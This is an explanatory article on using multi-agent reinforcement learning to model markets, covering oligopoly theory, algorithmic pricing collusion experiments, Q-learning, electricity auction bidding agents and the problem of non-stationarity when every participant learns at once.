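# Multi-agent reinforcement learning as a model of markets, and its limits in describing market rules

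## What does it mean to model a market as a group of learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn at once in a shared environment, each from the rewards its own actions bring. Researchers who apply it to markets represent each seller, bidder, electricity generator or trader as a separate program, called a learning agent. The agent picks a price or a bid, the simulated market calculates its profit, and over many rounds the agent comes to favour the choices that have been profitable. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists automated trading in electronic markets among the field's applications.

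The programs are recent, but the markets they trade in come mostly from nineteenth-century economics.

### Competing on quantity and on price

An oligopoly is a market with so few firms that each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Economists have two basic models of it. In Cournot's 1838 model, firms choose how much to produce, and total output determines the price. In Bertrand's 1883 model, firms choose prices, and buyers decide whom to buy from.

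Suppose two firms compete by choosing what quantity to produce. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the price equals 13 minus total output. If each firm makes 4 units, the price is 5 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing its own output while the other stays at 4, so these choices are a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own. If each firm made only 3 units, the price would be 7 and each would earn 18, the most they can earn together. But then either firm could raise its output to 4.5 units and earn 20.25, leaving the other with 13.5.

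Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* gives the general case. If the price starts at u and falls by v for every unit sold, and each of n firms has unit cost w, total output at the Nash equilibrium is n(u − w)/(v(n + 1)). A monopolist would produce (u − w)/(2v). As the number of firms grows, the Nash output rises towards (u − w)/v, where the price equals the unit cost.

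Price competition between identical products is much harsher. The cheaper seller takes every customer, so two firms undercut each other down to cost. But few real sellers lose all their customers over a cent, and simulations mostly use logit demand, in which a small price difference moves only some of the buyers.

### Two sellers with logit demand

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues used one such market for the best-known experiment in this field, and others have reused it. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) treats logit price competition between two firms as the literature's standard benchmark.

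Two sellers each offer one product, which costs 1 to supply (c = 1). Its quality index is 2 (a = 2), and the index for buying nothing is 0. The share of buyers who choose seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / ( e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1 )

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the 1 at the end stands for the buyers who walk away. The parameter μ, here 0.25, measures how different the two products are in buyers' eyes. As μ shrinks towards zero, everyone goes to the cheaper seller and Bertrand's original model comes back. Seller 1's profit is its margin times its share, (p₁ − c) × q₁.

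To find the Nash price, suppose seller 1 raises its price slightly. It earns a little more from every buyer who stays, and it loses its margin on those who leave. With logit demand, the share that leaves per unit of price is q(1 − q)/μ, and the gain and the loss balance when

p − c = μ/(1 − q)

Two identical sellers both satisfy this when each charges 1.473, serves 47.1% of the buyers and earns 0.223. Neither gains by changing its price alone. For example, against a rival charging 1.473, a seller earns 0.218 at a price of either 1.40 or 1.55.

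Now let a single owner control both products. A buyer who switches from one to the other costs this owner nothing, so only the buyers who give up altogether count as lost. The condition becomes

p − c = μ/(1 − q₁ − q₂)

and its solution is 1.925, the monopoly price, with a profit of 0.337 on each product. More than a quarter of the buyers now buy nothing, against fewer than 6% at the Nash price.

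| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's share | Seller 2's share | Buy nothing | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47.1% | 47.1% | 5.7% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36.5% | 36.5% | 27.0% | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 1.662 | 1.925 | 62.2% | 21.7% | 16.1% | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, measure prices with a collusion index, which is the observed price minus the Nash price, divided by the monopoly price minus the Nash price. The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano's group calculates the same ratio for profits and calls it the profit gain.

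The two scales give different numbers for the same market. If both sellers charge 1.70, the collusion index is 0.50 but the profit gain is 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and is almost flat near the monopoly price. A study that reports a profit gain of 0.7 may therefore have found the same prices as one that reports a collusion index of 0.5, so comparing studies requires knowing which scale each one uses.

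A supracompetitive price is a price above the competitive benchmark, which here is the Nash price and in some other markets is a bid at marginal cost. The term describes only how high the price is. Sellers who retaliate against price cuts can produce such a price, and so can programs that never learned to price well.

### What repetition changes

If the two sellers met only once, they would not both keep charging the monopoly price of 1.925. As the table's last row shows, a seller whose rival charges 1.925 does best by charging about 1.662, which earns it 0.412 and cuts the rival's profit to 0.201. Economists call one round of the market, taken on its own, the stage game, and its only stable point is a price of 1.473.

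Sellers who compete repeatedly can react to what happened in earlier rounds. The simplest way for them to hold a high price is a trigger strategy, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trace to the economist James Friedman. Each seller charges the monopoly price until somebody undercuts it, then charges the Nash price for ever. Whether undercutting is profitable then depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight on next round's profit relative to this round's. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another round.

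A seller who sticks to the monopoly price earns 0.3375 in every round, which is worth

0.3375/(1 − δ)

A seller who undercuts earns 0.4117 once and the Nash profit from then on, which is worth

0.4117 + 0.2229 × δ/(1 − δ)

Sticking is at least as good when

δ ≥ (0.4117 − 0.3375)/(0.4117 − 0.2229) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues put the discount factor above which keeping the price up is worth more than undercutting at about 0.4 for their market. At their usual discount factor of 0.95, keeping the price up is worth 6.75 and undercutting is worth 4.65. At 0.30, undercutting is worth slightly more, at 0.51 against 0.48.

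The threat also has to be one that a seller would carry out. This one is, because once both sellers charge the Nash price, neither gains by charging anything else. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) contains a formal result of this kind for a general pricing game. If sellers put enough weight on the future, trigger strategies are subgame perfect, meaning that they remain an equilibrium in every situation the game could reach, including right after a betrayal.

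A threshold of 0.39 is easy to meet. A seller who changes prices once a day and discounts money at 5% a year has a δ of about 0.9999. The monopoly price is also the hardest to sustain. If both sellers charge 1.70, a seller earns 0.304 by keeping that price and 0.321 by making the best undercut (about 1.57), and the threshold drops to about 0.17.

So many prices, including the Nash price, can be stable once sellers are patient. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, connect this to the folk theorem of Fudenberg and Maskin, which shows that many outcomes become self-enforcing if players care enough about the future and can observe each other. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes sellers would reach, or how they would reach any of them without communicating. Pai and colleagues identify this as the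 gap in the theory, and models with learning agents are meant to address it.

### The market as a Markov game

Trigger strategies need sellers who can see and remember each other's prices. To put that into a simulation, researchers describe the market as a Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Littman brought this framework into reinforcement learning in 1994. It has four parts, plus a discount factor:

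- a set of states, which hold everything that an agent's choice may depend on;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a reward function for each agent, which takes the state and everybody's actions and returns that agent's reward;
- a transition function, which takes the same inputs and returns the probability of each possible next state.

Each agent tries to maximize its expected discounted sum of rewards. With one agent, this is a Markov decision process, the ordinary setting of reinforcement learning. With many agents and a stage game that never changes, it is a repeated game, as Shoham, Powers and Grenager note in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006).

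In the two-seller market, the actions are prices and the reward is the profit formula above. Demand never changes, so the states serve only as memory. Calvano and colleagues let the state be the pair of prices from the previous round, which is just enough for one seller to respond to the other's price cut. The transition function is then trivial, because the prices charged in one round are the state in the next.

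These functions encode the market rules. A platform that takes a commission changes the reward function, while a price cap removes some actions. In some older models, firms take turns setting prices and hold each price for two periods, which changes the transition function. Calvano and colleagues warn that this change is probably not harmless, since such commitment may make it easier for firms to coordinate. The choice of state also depends on market rules. Calvano and colleagues justify theirs by noting that Amazon's interface lets sellers look up current and past prices with a simple query. If a marketplace hid rivals' prices, the state would have to leave them out.

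In an auction, the reward function has to compute much more. It sorts the bids, determines who trades and at what price, and calculates each bidder's profit. In any market, the model's functions immediately return one result for every possible combination of bids, without exceptions. The simulation depends on this completeness, which real market rules seldom have.

### Q-learning

The framework so far does not include learning. Most of these studies add it with Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. In its simplest, tabular form, a Q-learning agent consists of a table of numbers and a rule for updating them.

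In the two-seller market, each seller chooses among 15 prices, evenly spaced from 1.43 to 1.97. The state is the pair of prices from the last round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. The table has a row for each state and a column for each price, which makes 3,375 cells. The cell for state s and price p holds Q(s, p), an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging p now and pricing as well as possible afterwards.

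After each round the agent changes one cell, the one for the state it was in and the price it charged:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in the next state)

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest outcome, which is the profit π from this round plus the discounted value of the best price in the next state. The learning rate α is the weight on the latest outcome. At α = 0.15, the value that Calvano's group used for most of its detailed analysis, a cell's starting value still has about a fifth of the weight after ten updates.

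Suppose both sellers charged roughly the monopoly price last round, and seller 1's table has 6.00 in the cell for a price of 1.66. Seller 1 tries 1.66 and earns 0.41. The market is now in a new state, with one price low and one high, where the best entry in seller 1's table is 5.00. With δ = 0.95, the cell becomes 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.41 + 0.95 × 5.00), which is 5.87. (The 6.00 and the 5.00 are made up, but the scale is right, since at this discount factor earning the Nash profit for ever is worth 4.46 and the monopoly profit 6.75.) The estimated value of the undercut fell even though it earned more than usual in that round, because it led to a state in which earlier rounds had gone badly. In this way, a table can come to include the effects of retaliation even though no entry represents a rival's intentions.

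The formula doesn't include demand, costs or the Nash price, so the agent has to learn what prices do by trying them, including ones that currently look poor. This is called exploration. Calvano and colleagues use the simplest method: with probability ε the agent picks a price at random, and otherwise it picks the price with the highest entry. The value of ε starts at 1 and shrinks as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds. At β = 0.000004, a seller still picks its price at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 rounds, and about one time in 55 after a million.

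Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, used a smoother method, in which the probability of choosing an action rises with its Q-value. The probabilities follow the same logit formula as the buyers' choices above, with Q-values in place of product quality and price.

### What makes the agents independent

Two sellers who each run this recipe with their own table are independent learners. Albrecht and colleagues define independent learning as applying a single-agent method to each agent separately, essentially ignoring the others' presence.

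An independent learner may still observe its rival. In the two-seller market, the rival's last price is half of the state, but the agent has no model of where that price came from. The price enters its table only as a number that helps predict profit, as yesterday's temperature might for an ice-cream seller. An alternative is for the agent to predict what others will do, either by estimating their strategies from past play or by solving for an equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues set that approach aside because they considered it still largely unsettled.

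Independent learning is simple and fits a market in which firms do not share their software. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner finds the best policy if the probabilities governing its environment are fixed and it keeps trying every action in every state. But a seller whose rival is also learning faces a changing environment, and no general proof covers that case. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to run their sellers and check afterwards whether their strategies had settled.

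### Two readings of the same simulation

The recipe does not determine what the two tables stand for, and researchers have taken them to stand for two quite different things.

On one reading, the learning agents stand for people and companies. Waltman and Kaymak use Q-learning to model how firms learn. They justify this partly with laboratory experiments in which people act as two competing firms that choose how much to produce. The players quite often hold output down together, and Q-learning was one of very few models of individual learning that reproduced this. Shoham and colleagues call this kind of work descriptive and ask for strong justification of the learning rule, typically a match with how people behave in experiments. They also complain that researchers sometimes rush to prove that a learning process converges before giving any reason to think that anyone learns that way.

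On the other reading, the tables represent the software that some firms already use to set prices, and the simulation forecasts what happens when that software learns. Calvano and colleagues present their work this way. They cite a study by Chen, Mislove and Wilson of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. The forecast applies only if companies run similar programs and train them in a similar way, and the evidence on this is thin. Calvano and colleagues concede that little is known about the software firms actually use. They chose Q-learning because computer scientists use it widely and because it has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

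Slow learning is a bigger problem for the model if the agents represent people than if they represent pricing software. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A manager who sets one price a day would need about 2,300 years. The model therefore fails as a literal account of how people learn, and anyone who uses it to describe people has to argue that they reach similar behaviour by a much shorter route. A program that changes its price every minute would need about 590 days, which is slow but possible, and a company could avoid the wait by training the program in a simulator before using it with customers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as the normal case. The training would need a simulated rival, though the company has probably never seen the real rival's software.

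## Why use learning agents instead of computing the equilibrium?

Finding the Nash price in the two-seller market takes a few lines of algebra. Training two Q-learning agents in the same market takes hundreds of thousands of rounds, and they may not end up at the Nash price. In a market that simple, learning agents are worth using only if the question is about learning itself. The broader argument for using them is that some markets are too hard to solve algebraically, and the usual example is electricity.

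### How an equilibrium model works

In a wholesale electricity auction, generators offer quantities of power at various prices, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. In many of these auctions, the most expensive accepted offer sets the price for everybody. A generator large enough to move that price has to work out how the operator would respond to each possible bid. Modellers write this as a bi-level problem, in which the operator's cost minimisation is nested inside the generator's profit maximisation.

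The standard method replaces the inner problem with the equations its solution must satisfy, which leaves a single optimisation. This works reliably only if the inner problem is convex, roughly meaning it has one valley and no jumps. *A Learning-based Optimal Market Bidding Strategy for Price-Maker Energy Storage* (2021) points out that the problem is not guaranteed to be convex in an energy market. For instance, a power plant is either on or off, which puts a jump in the problem.

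This gives the best bid for one generator. To find an equilibrium, a modeller can use iterated best response, in which each generator in turn solves its problem against the others' latest bids until none wants to change its bid. If the process stops, it has found a Nash equilibrium, but in some games it cycles forever.

Renshaw-Whitman notes that these methods can determine optimal behaviour exactly but have trouble when a plant makes several consecutive bids and each one changes what it can do next. The methods also need the rivals' bids as an input, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Based Reinforcement Learning for Joint Bidding* (2022) objects that real bidders don't usually have that information.

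### What a learner needs instead

A learning agent avoids these problems by treating the auction as a black box. It submits a bid and the simulator returns a profit. A start-up cost lowers that profit, and the profit function doesn't need to be continuous. The agent observes rivals' bids only through the resulting prices. *Towards a fully RL-based Market Simulator* (Ardon, Vadori and colleagues, 2021) makes this case for financial markets, arguing that a well-designed reward and the rules of the game are enough to replace the trading strategies that modellers had been writing by hand.

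Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues (2025) applied both approaches to the same problem in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets*. They modelled the German and Austrian markets for reserve power, which keeps the grid stable when supply and demand differ, using demand data from January to August 2024. Eight producers each submitted up to five price-quantity pairs. The researchers proved that an equilibrium exists and then used four methods to search for outcomes. The Gini index in the last column measures how unequally the producers share the profit, with 0 meaning equal shares.

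| Method | Training | Running the full data | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated best response | none | about 8 hours | 0.43 |
| One joint optimisation | none | about 10 minutes | 0.51 |
| 4 learners, 4 producers bidding at marginal cost | about 1.5 hours | about 3 seconds | 0.64 |
| 8 learners | about 2 hours | about 4 seconds | 0.77 |

The learners were faster than one exact method and slower than the other, but they are much faster than both when the modeller wants many runs. They also produced lower costs for the market operators and a much less equal split of the profit.

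Morri and colleagues give reasons not to trust the exact methods, whose equations leave out much of the competition. The joint optimisation maximises the producers' total profit, as if one coordinator ran them all, so it rules out competition. In the best-response version, each producer calculates its own market price, which lets it bid very high without suffering for it. However, the learning agents' result is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium.

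### Simulated people and random traders

Economists used simple learning agents long before neural networks made such agents powerful. In the 1990s Alvin Roth and Ido Erev used reinforcement to describe how people play games in the laboratory. In their basic model, a player has a propensity for each possible choice and picks each choice with a probability proportional to its propensity. The payoff from a choice is then added to its propensity. The player doesn't compute an equilibrium or model the opponent.

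*Machine learning applications for electricity market agent-based models* (2022), a review, cites electricity market models that use modified versions of the rule. The evidence for the original rule came from people playing games, so it may not apply to a generating company with a trading desk.

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder asked how much intelligence a market needs. Their "zero-intelligence" traders were programs that made random offers, and in the main version the only restriction was that they could not trade at a loss. In a double auction, where buyers and sellers both call out prices, these programs captured nearly all the available gains from trade.

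Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and a seller can supply it for 4. Each round the buyer bids a random amount between 0 and 10, the seller asks for a random amount between 4 and 10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. This happens in 30% of rounds, so the chance that they trade within ten rounds is 97%. If the seller's cost were 11, they could never trade, which is the right outcome because the cost would exceed the buyer's value. The no-loss restriction and the repeated chances to trade produce these results without any clever bargaining.

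Given this result, a modeller who puts sophisticated agents into a simulated market cannot assume that they are the reason it is efficient. But the result concerns only total gains from trade, and random traders never hold back supply to push up the price. Studying market power requires agents that at least pursue profit.

### The Lucas critique

The other argument for learners is about changes in the rules. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised estimating people's behaviour from past data and then using the estimates to predict the effects of a new policy. His point, as paraphrased in *ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was that decision rules vary with the environment, so a change of policy invalidates a model that treats those rules as fixed.

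Suppose two identical generators each have a capacity of 50 units and a cost of 20 per unit. Demand is always 70, no bid may exceed 100, and the higher accepted bid sets the price for both. Neither generator can serve the whole market, so the higher bidder sells the remaining 20 units. It earns the most from them by bidding 100, for a profit of 80 × 20 = 1,600. If it instead undercut the other generator's bid, L, it would sell 50 units at a price of L and earn (L − 20) × 50, which is no more than 1,600 as long as L is at most 52. In equilibrium, then, one generator bids 100, the other bids anything up to 52, and the price is 100.

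Suppose an economist has watched this market for years and seen the low bidder bid 45. The regulator then cuts the price cap to 60. If the low bidder kept bidding 45 and the high bidder moved to the new cap, the price would be 60 and the high bidder would earn only 40 × 20 = 800. It could earn almost 1,250 by undercutting 45, so the old pattern is no longer an equilibrium. Under the new cap the low bid has to be 36 or less, which the economist's data do not show.

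Advocates of learning agents propose changing a market rule in the simulator and letting the agents learn again. Evans and colleagues build this into a two-layer system. The outer layer sets features of the environment, such as tax rates, and the agents in the inner layer observe them and adapt.

Modellers don't always retrain their agents when the rules change. Morri and colleagues studied what happens when Germany and Austria can sell each other more reserve power. They trained their agents at one pair of export limits and used the same agents at all the others. With eight learners, German costs fell steadily as the limits rose. That may well be right, but it relies on bidding behaviour learned under the original limits, which is the practice Lucas criticised.

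A modeller who fully retrains the agents under a new rule no longer assumes that behaviour stays the same, but still assumes that the way of learning, the goal and the information do. This is fairly plausible if the agents represent pricing software that a company will keep using, but less so if they represent companies, which might respond to a new rule by changing their aims or replacing their traders. The modeller also assumes that the real participants will have time to reach the behaviour that the simulated ones reached after thousands of rounds.

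The critique also applies, in another form, to models fitted to real people. In one demonstration, Evans and colleagues use data from a laboratory market where prices swing more than they would among perfectly rational participants. They adjust how rational their agents are until the simulated prices closely match the data. But they estimate this degree of rationality from past behaviour, and it too might change with the rules.

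### Testing learners against a known answer

Relearning helps only if the agents learn well. The generator duopoly above is a good test of this because its equilibrium is already known. Researchers have run it with agents that use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method that replaces the Q-table with two neural networks. One network picks a bid, which can be any number in the allowed range, and the other estimates how much that bid will be worth.

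With good settings, the two agents reached an equilibrium in 99 or 100 of 100 runs of 15,000 rounds each. Which agent became the high bidder was random. When each agent had enough capacity to meet all demand alone, both bids fell to cost, as theory predicts.

Adding sellers gave each agent more rivals whose behaviour kept changing, and made the equilibrium harder to reach. In the version without capacity limits, the agents reached the equilibrium in all 100 runs with two sellers, in 95 of 100 with three, and in one of 20 with five. With seven sellers they never reached it, even after 100,000 rounds.

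Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, removed that difficulty by training a single generator against a rival whose bids never changed. The rival offered 1,000 megawatts in ten steps, so the market price could take only ten values, and the researchers found the best possible profit by checking each one. The learner had to submit a ten-step bid curve whose prices never went down.

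A neural network's raw outputs usually break the rule that prices must not fall along the curve, so modellers correct them afterwards. Some sort the prices, some raise any price that is lower than the one before, and some pick the nearest valid curve. With each of these corrections, the learner fell between 31% and 33% short of the best profit. Xu and colleagues instead had the network output only positive increments, so the curve always rises. With the same learning algorithm, the shortfall was 3.3%.

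Their explanation is that the repairs create a mismatch between the algorithm's outputs and the bids it submits. Sorting, for example, turns the outputs (50, 30) and (30, 50) into the same bid, but the algorithm treats them as different actions. I expect this accounts for much of the gap, though the comparison isn't entirely clean because the successful version could also choose the width of each step and the others could not.

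During training, profit in the three poor versions rose quickly and then levelled off, which modellers usually take as proof that learning has worked. Xu and colleagues complain that most electricity studies check only this curve and never measure the distance from equilibrium, although any comparison of market rules depends on that distance.

At a larger scale, *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?* (Harder, Mitridati and colleagues, 2024) compares learned bidding with a bi-level model that includes on-off decisions, in a case study of 150 power plants. The learners fell short of the optimum, partly because they learned imperfectly and partly because the optimum assumes complete knowledge of the system, which they did not have. The paper calls the second part the information gap cost, and it would affect a real bidder too. A learner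 that falls short may therefore be a more realistic model of a bidder than the optimum.

When every participant learns and nobody can derive the equilibrium, the modeller can still partially test whether the agents are near one. The modeller freezes all agents but one, retrains that one, and measures how much more it can earn. This best-response gain is zero for every agent at a Nash equilibrium. Xu and colleagues ran this test on ten generators in a standard test grid with transmission limits and start-up constraints. The largest gain was 1.27%, the average was 0.20%, and six generators gained nothing.

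The real gains could be higher than these figures. The six zeros stand for cases in which the retrained generator earned less than before, in one case by 2.7%. A true best response can never earn less than the old strategy, since the generator could simply keep that strategy. So the search fell short of the best response by at least 2.7% in that case, which is more than the largest gain it found.

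### What the modeller decides

An equilibrium depends on the market's costs, demand and rules, but a learned outcome also depends on choices unrelated to the market. In the generator duopoly, the researchers tried three ways of scaling the numbers inside the neural networks. When the agents had no record of the previous round's bids, one method led to equilibrium in nearly every run and another in only about 77%. The most reliable method also made the agents undercut each other less often along the way, so the choice of scaling method acted as an assumption about how competitive the firms are.

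The length of the agents' memory also mattered. In the version where both bids should fall to cost, agents that learned from their last 50,000 rounds had not fully reached cost after 100,000 rounds. Agents that learned from their last 500 rounds reached it quickly and stayed there, while those that learned from only their last 129 or 256 reached it quickly but did not always stay.

The reward is the modeller's most important choice, and it isn't always profit. Morri and colleagues trained their producers on a signal other than profit. The tutorial for ASSUME, an electricity-market simulator, teaches users to shape bidding with rewards based on profit or regret, and has them write their own. In the simulator that Ardon and colleagues built, dealers pursue a mixture of profit and a target market share, and the modeller sets the weights, which can range from profit alone to market share alone.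 If dealers that pursue only market share start a price war, the cause may be the modeller's choice of weights.

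## What goes wrong when every participant learns at once?

The learners in the generator experiments found the equilibrium less often as the number of sellers grew. Convergence proofs such as Watkins and Dayan's do not cover these learners, because the proofs assume a fixed environment.

If a seller's rival follows an unchanging strategy, even a partly random one, each price has a true average value, which the seller can learn by trying that price enough times. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, note that the learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace.

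If the rival also learns, its strategy changes between trials. The seller's early and late trials then sample different markets, so its estimates have no single average to approach. This problem is called non-stationarity, and the seller partly causes it. When the seller changes its price, its rival's profits change, so the rival learns something new and changes its own price. Arslan and Yüksel see no reason to expect convergence when everybody runs Q-learning this way, and they point to a game in which it oscillates persistently.

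### An example with two actions

Suppose an agent can choose action A or B, while its rival chooses L or H. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Rival plays L | Rival plays H | Average over an even record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

An independent learner keeps one value estimate for each action. If the rival played L in half of the rounds on record and H in the other half, the agent values A at 2 and B at 1.5, so it picks A. Suppose the rival then learns to play H every time. B now earns 2 and A earns nothing, but the agent still picks A because half of its record comes from rounds in which the rival played L.

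With a learning rate of 0.15, this mistake lasts two rounds. A's value falls from 2 to 1.7 and then to 1.445, which is below B's 1.5, so the agent switches to B. At a learning rate of 0.01, the switch would take 29 rounds. But fast learning bases estimates on a few recent rounds, so chance can easily throw them off.

Other mistakes do not correct themselves. Suppose the rival has played H for so long that the agent values A at 0 and B at 2, so it plays B. The rival then switches to L for good. B now gives a reward of 1, and its value falls from 2 to 1 and stays there. A would give 4, but its value is still 0, so an agent that has stopped exploring will never try it again.

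### Prediction error and best-response gain

In that last situation, the agent expects a profit of 1 from its bid and receives 1, so its prediction error (expected profit minus received profit) is 0, but its best-response gain is 3. Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues (2024) therefore use both measures in *Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*. They call the prediction error the TD-error, short for temporal difference, and the best-response gain the optimality deficit.

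An agent's prediction error can be low even when its best-response gain is high, because the error depends only on the bid the agent makes, while the gain also depends on the bids it has given up. Once everyone's behaviour stops changing, each agent keeps seeing the same result and its forecast becomes accurate, whether or not its bid is a good one.

A small best-response gain doesn't mean the market's outcome is settled either. When Xu and colleagues retrained their ten generators one at a time, generator 7 raised its profit by 531, or 0.44%, but the combined profit of all ten fell by about 17,300, or 1%. So a change in strategy that gains a generator almost nothing may reduce the others' combined profit by more than thirty times as much.

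### The bidding experiments

Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues simulated a day-ahead auction, in which generators bid to supply power for the next day. Buyers were willing to pay 500 − 2Q for the last of Q units. The agents trained on 100,000 market clearings and explored only during the first half. Each auction was modelled separately, with no earlier prices for the agents to react to.

The first agents were independent learners with Q-tables. In the basic version, each had 50 megawatts to sell at a marginal cost of 20. It could offer 50%, 75% or 100% of its capacity at one of ten prices, from half its cost to ten times its cost. A single agent ended with both its prediction error and its best-response gain near zero. With three agents, the prediction error was still close to zero but the best-response gain was not. In another version, where costs and capacities varied and each agent saw only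 its own, the prediction error also stayed large, as expected when an agent's profit depends on facts it cannot see.

The three agents' failure is surprising because the right bid is easy to work out by hand. Even if each agent offers all 50 of its megawatts, buyers will pay 200 for the total of 150, and nobody can ask for more than 200. All the power on offer therefore always sells, and the asking prices make no difference. Each agent earns the most by selling all 50 megawatts, whatever the other two do.

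The agents could miss the equilibrium because their profit estimates are out of date. Suppose each agent learned its estimate for full output, 9,000, in rounds when both rivals also sold everything. If all three now offer 75% of their capacity, the price is 275 and each earns about 9,560. Their estimates for 75% output soon reach that figure, and since it is more than 9,000, no agent returns to full output. But an agent that did would earn 11,500, because its rivals are now selling less. The price is 75 above its equilibrium level, although no agent has threatened another.

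The settings probably made such errors more likely. The learning rate was 0.99, which under the usual formula means the latest profit almost completely replaces the old estimate. This is harmless for a lone seller in a market without chance events, but with rivals, each estimate depends on what they happened to do in one round. Averaging over many exploratory rounds might well have led to the right bid, so the experiment doesn't show that every independent learner would fail here.

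The other experiments used neural networks, continuous bids and a marginal cost of 40. The independent learners ran DDPG, the two-network method from the generator duopoly. The alternative, multi-agent DDPG (MADDPG), uses centralised training, in which the value network takes the rivals' bids as inputs but the bidding network doesn't.

In the first of these markets, agents bid only a price, and the lowest bidder could serve the whole market. A monopolist should charge 270, and two competitors should end up pricing at cost. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues tested DDPG alone and then against a rival that always bid its marginal cost. Both gauges came out near zero, so DDPG can cope with a rival that doesn't change its behavior. Two DDPG learners competing against each other ended with a clearly positive best-response gain, while two MADDPG learners had much lower values on both gauges.

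In the second market, each agent has 200 megawatts of capacity and bids a price and a quantity. The DDPG learners earned more than the MADDPG learners and had a larger prediction error. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues warn that a regulator who relied on the DDPG simulation would wrongly conclude that the market encourages much more strategic behaviour than it does. That is plausible, but they did not measure the best-response gain in this market because its equilibrium is hard to derive, so the MADDPG learners' lower profits don't prove that their bids are closer to equilibrium.

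The evidence against independent learning is also less general than these results suggest. With good settings, the DDPG agents in the generator duopoly nearly always reached an equilibrium, but a very long memory slowed them down. The agents of Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues had a long memory of up to 25,000 clearings, a quarter of the run.

### What the convergence theorem proves

The MADDPG agents had the same long memory, but their old records stayed valid because they included the rival's bid. "I bid 60, the rival bid 55 and I earned nothing" remains true after the rival changes its price, whereas "I bid 60 and earned nothing" stops being useful.

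Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Each agent has a table with an entry for every combination of its own bid and its rival's. The theorem has three conditions:

- After each round, the agent changes only the entry for the combination that has just occurred.
- Each change reduces the gap between that entry and the true profit to at most a fraction ρ of its previous size, where ρ is less than 1.
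- Every combination whose entry is still wrong keeps occurring with a probability above zero.

Every entry then converges to the true profit with probability 1, because the learner keeps revisiting each wrong entry, and after N visits the entry's error is at most ρ^N times the original. With a learning rate of 0.15, ρ is 0.85, so the error is at most about 20% of its original size after ten visits and 0.03% after fifty. An independent learner can't generally meet the second condition, because its entry for a bid has no single true profit.

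In the example with two actions, the agent would learn all four payoffs exactly, even while its rival kept changing. But to choose between A and B, it also needs to know what the rival will do next. The theorem covers only the estimates, so it does not support Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues' conclusion that centralised training guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, which they use to justify adding a learning market designer to the game.

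The generator duopoly, with demand of 70, capacities of 50 and unit costs of 20, is a counterexample. Suppose the generators can bid only 40 or 100 and split the sales when their bids are equal.

| Bids | Profit of generator 1 | Profit of generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bid 100 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Both bid 40 | 700 | 700 |
| 1 bids 40, 2 bids 100 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| 1 bids 100, 2 bids 40 | 1,600 | 4,000 |

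If both generators have this table and always choose the best reply to the other's last bid, they can cycle indefinitely. If both bid 100, they both switch to 40, then both switch back to 100, and so on. Although their estimates are perfect, they never reach either equilibrium, in which one bids high and the other low.

The conditions are also hard to meet. Random demand breaks the second one, because the same pair of bids then earns different profits on different days. The third requires exploration to continue as long as any entry is wrong, but the experiments ended exploration halfway through. Neural networks don't satisfy the first, because adjusting the estimate for one pair of bids also changes the estimates for others. Renshaw-Whitman and colleagues accept that a proof for networks would be impractical.

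### The remedies and their costs

In *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) sort responses to non-stationarity by sophistication. An agent can ignore the problem, forget old experience, prepare for particular types of opponent, learn a model of the opponents it meets, or assume that those opponents are modelling it too. Centralised training does not fit into any one of these categories, because it changes what the agent can see while it learns.

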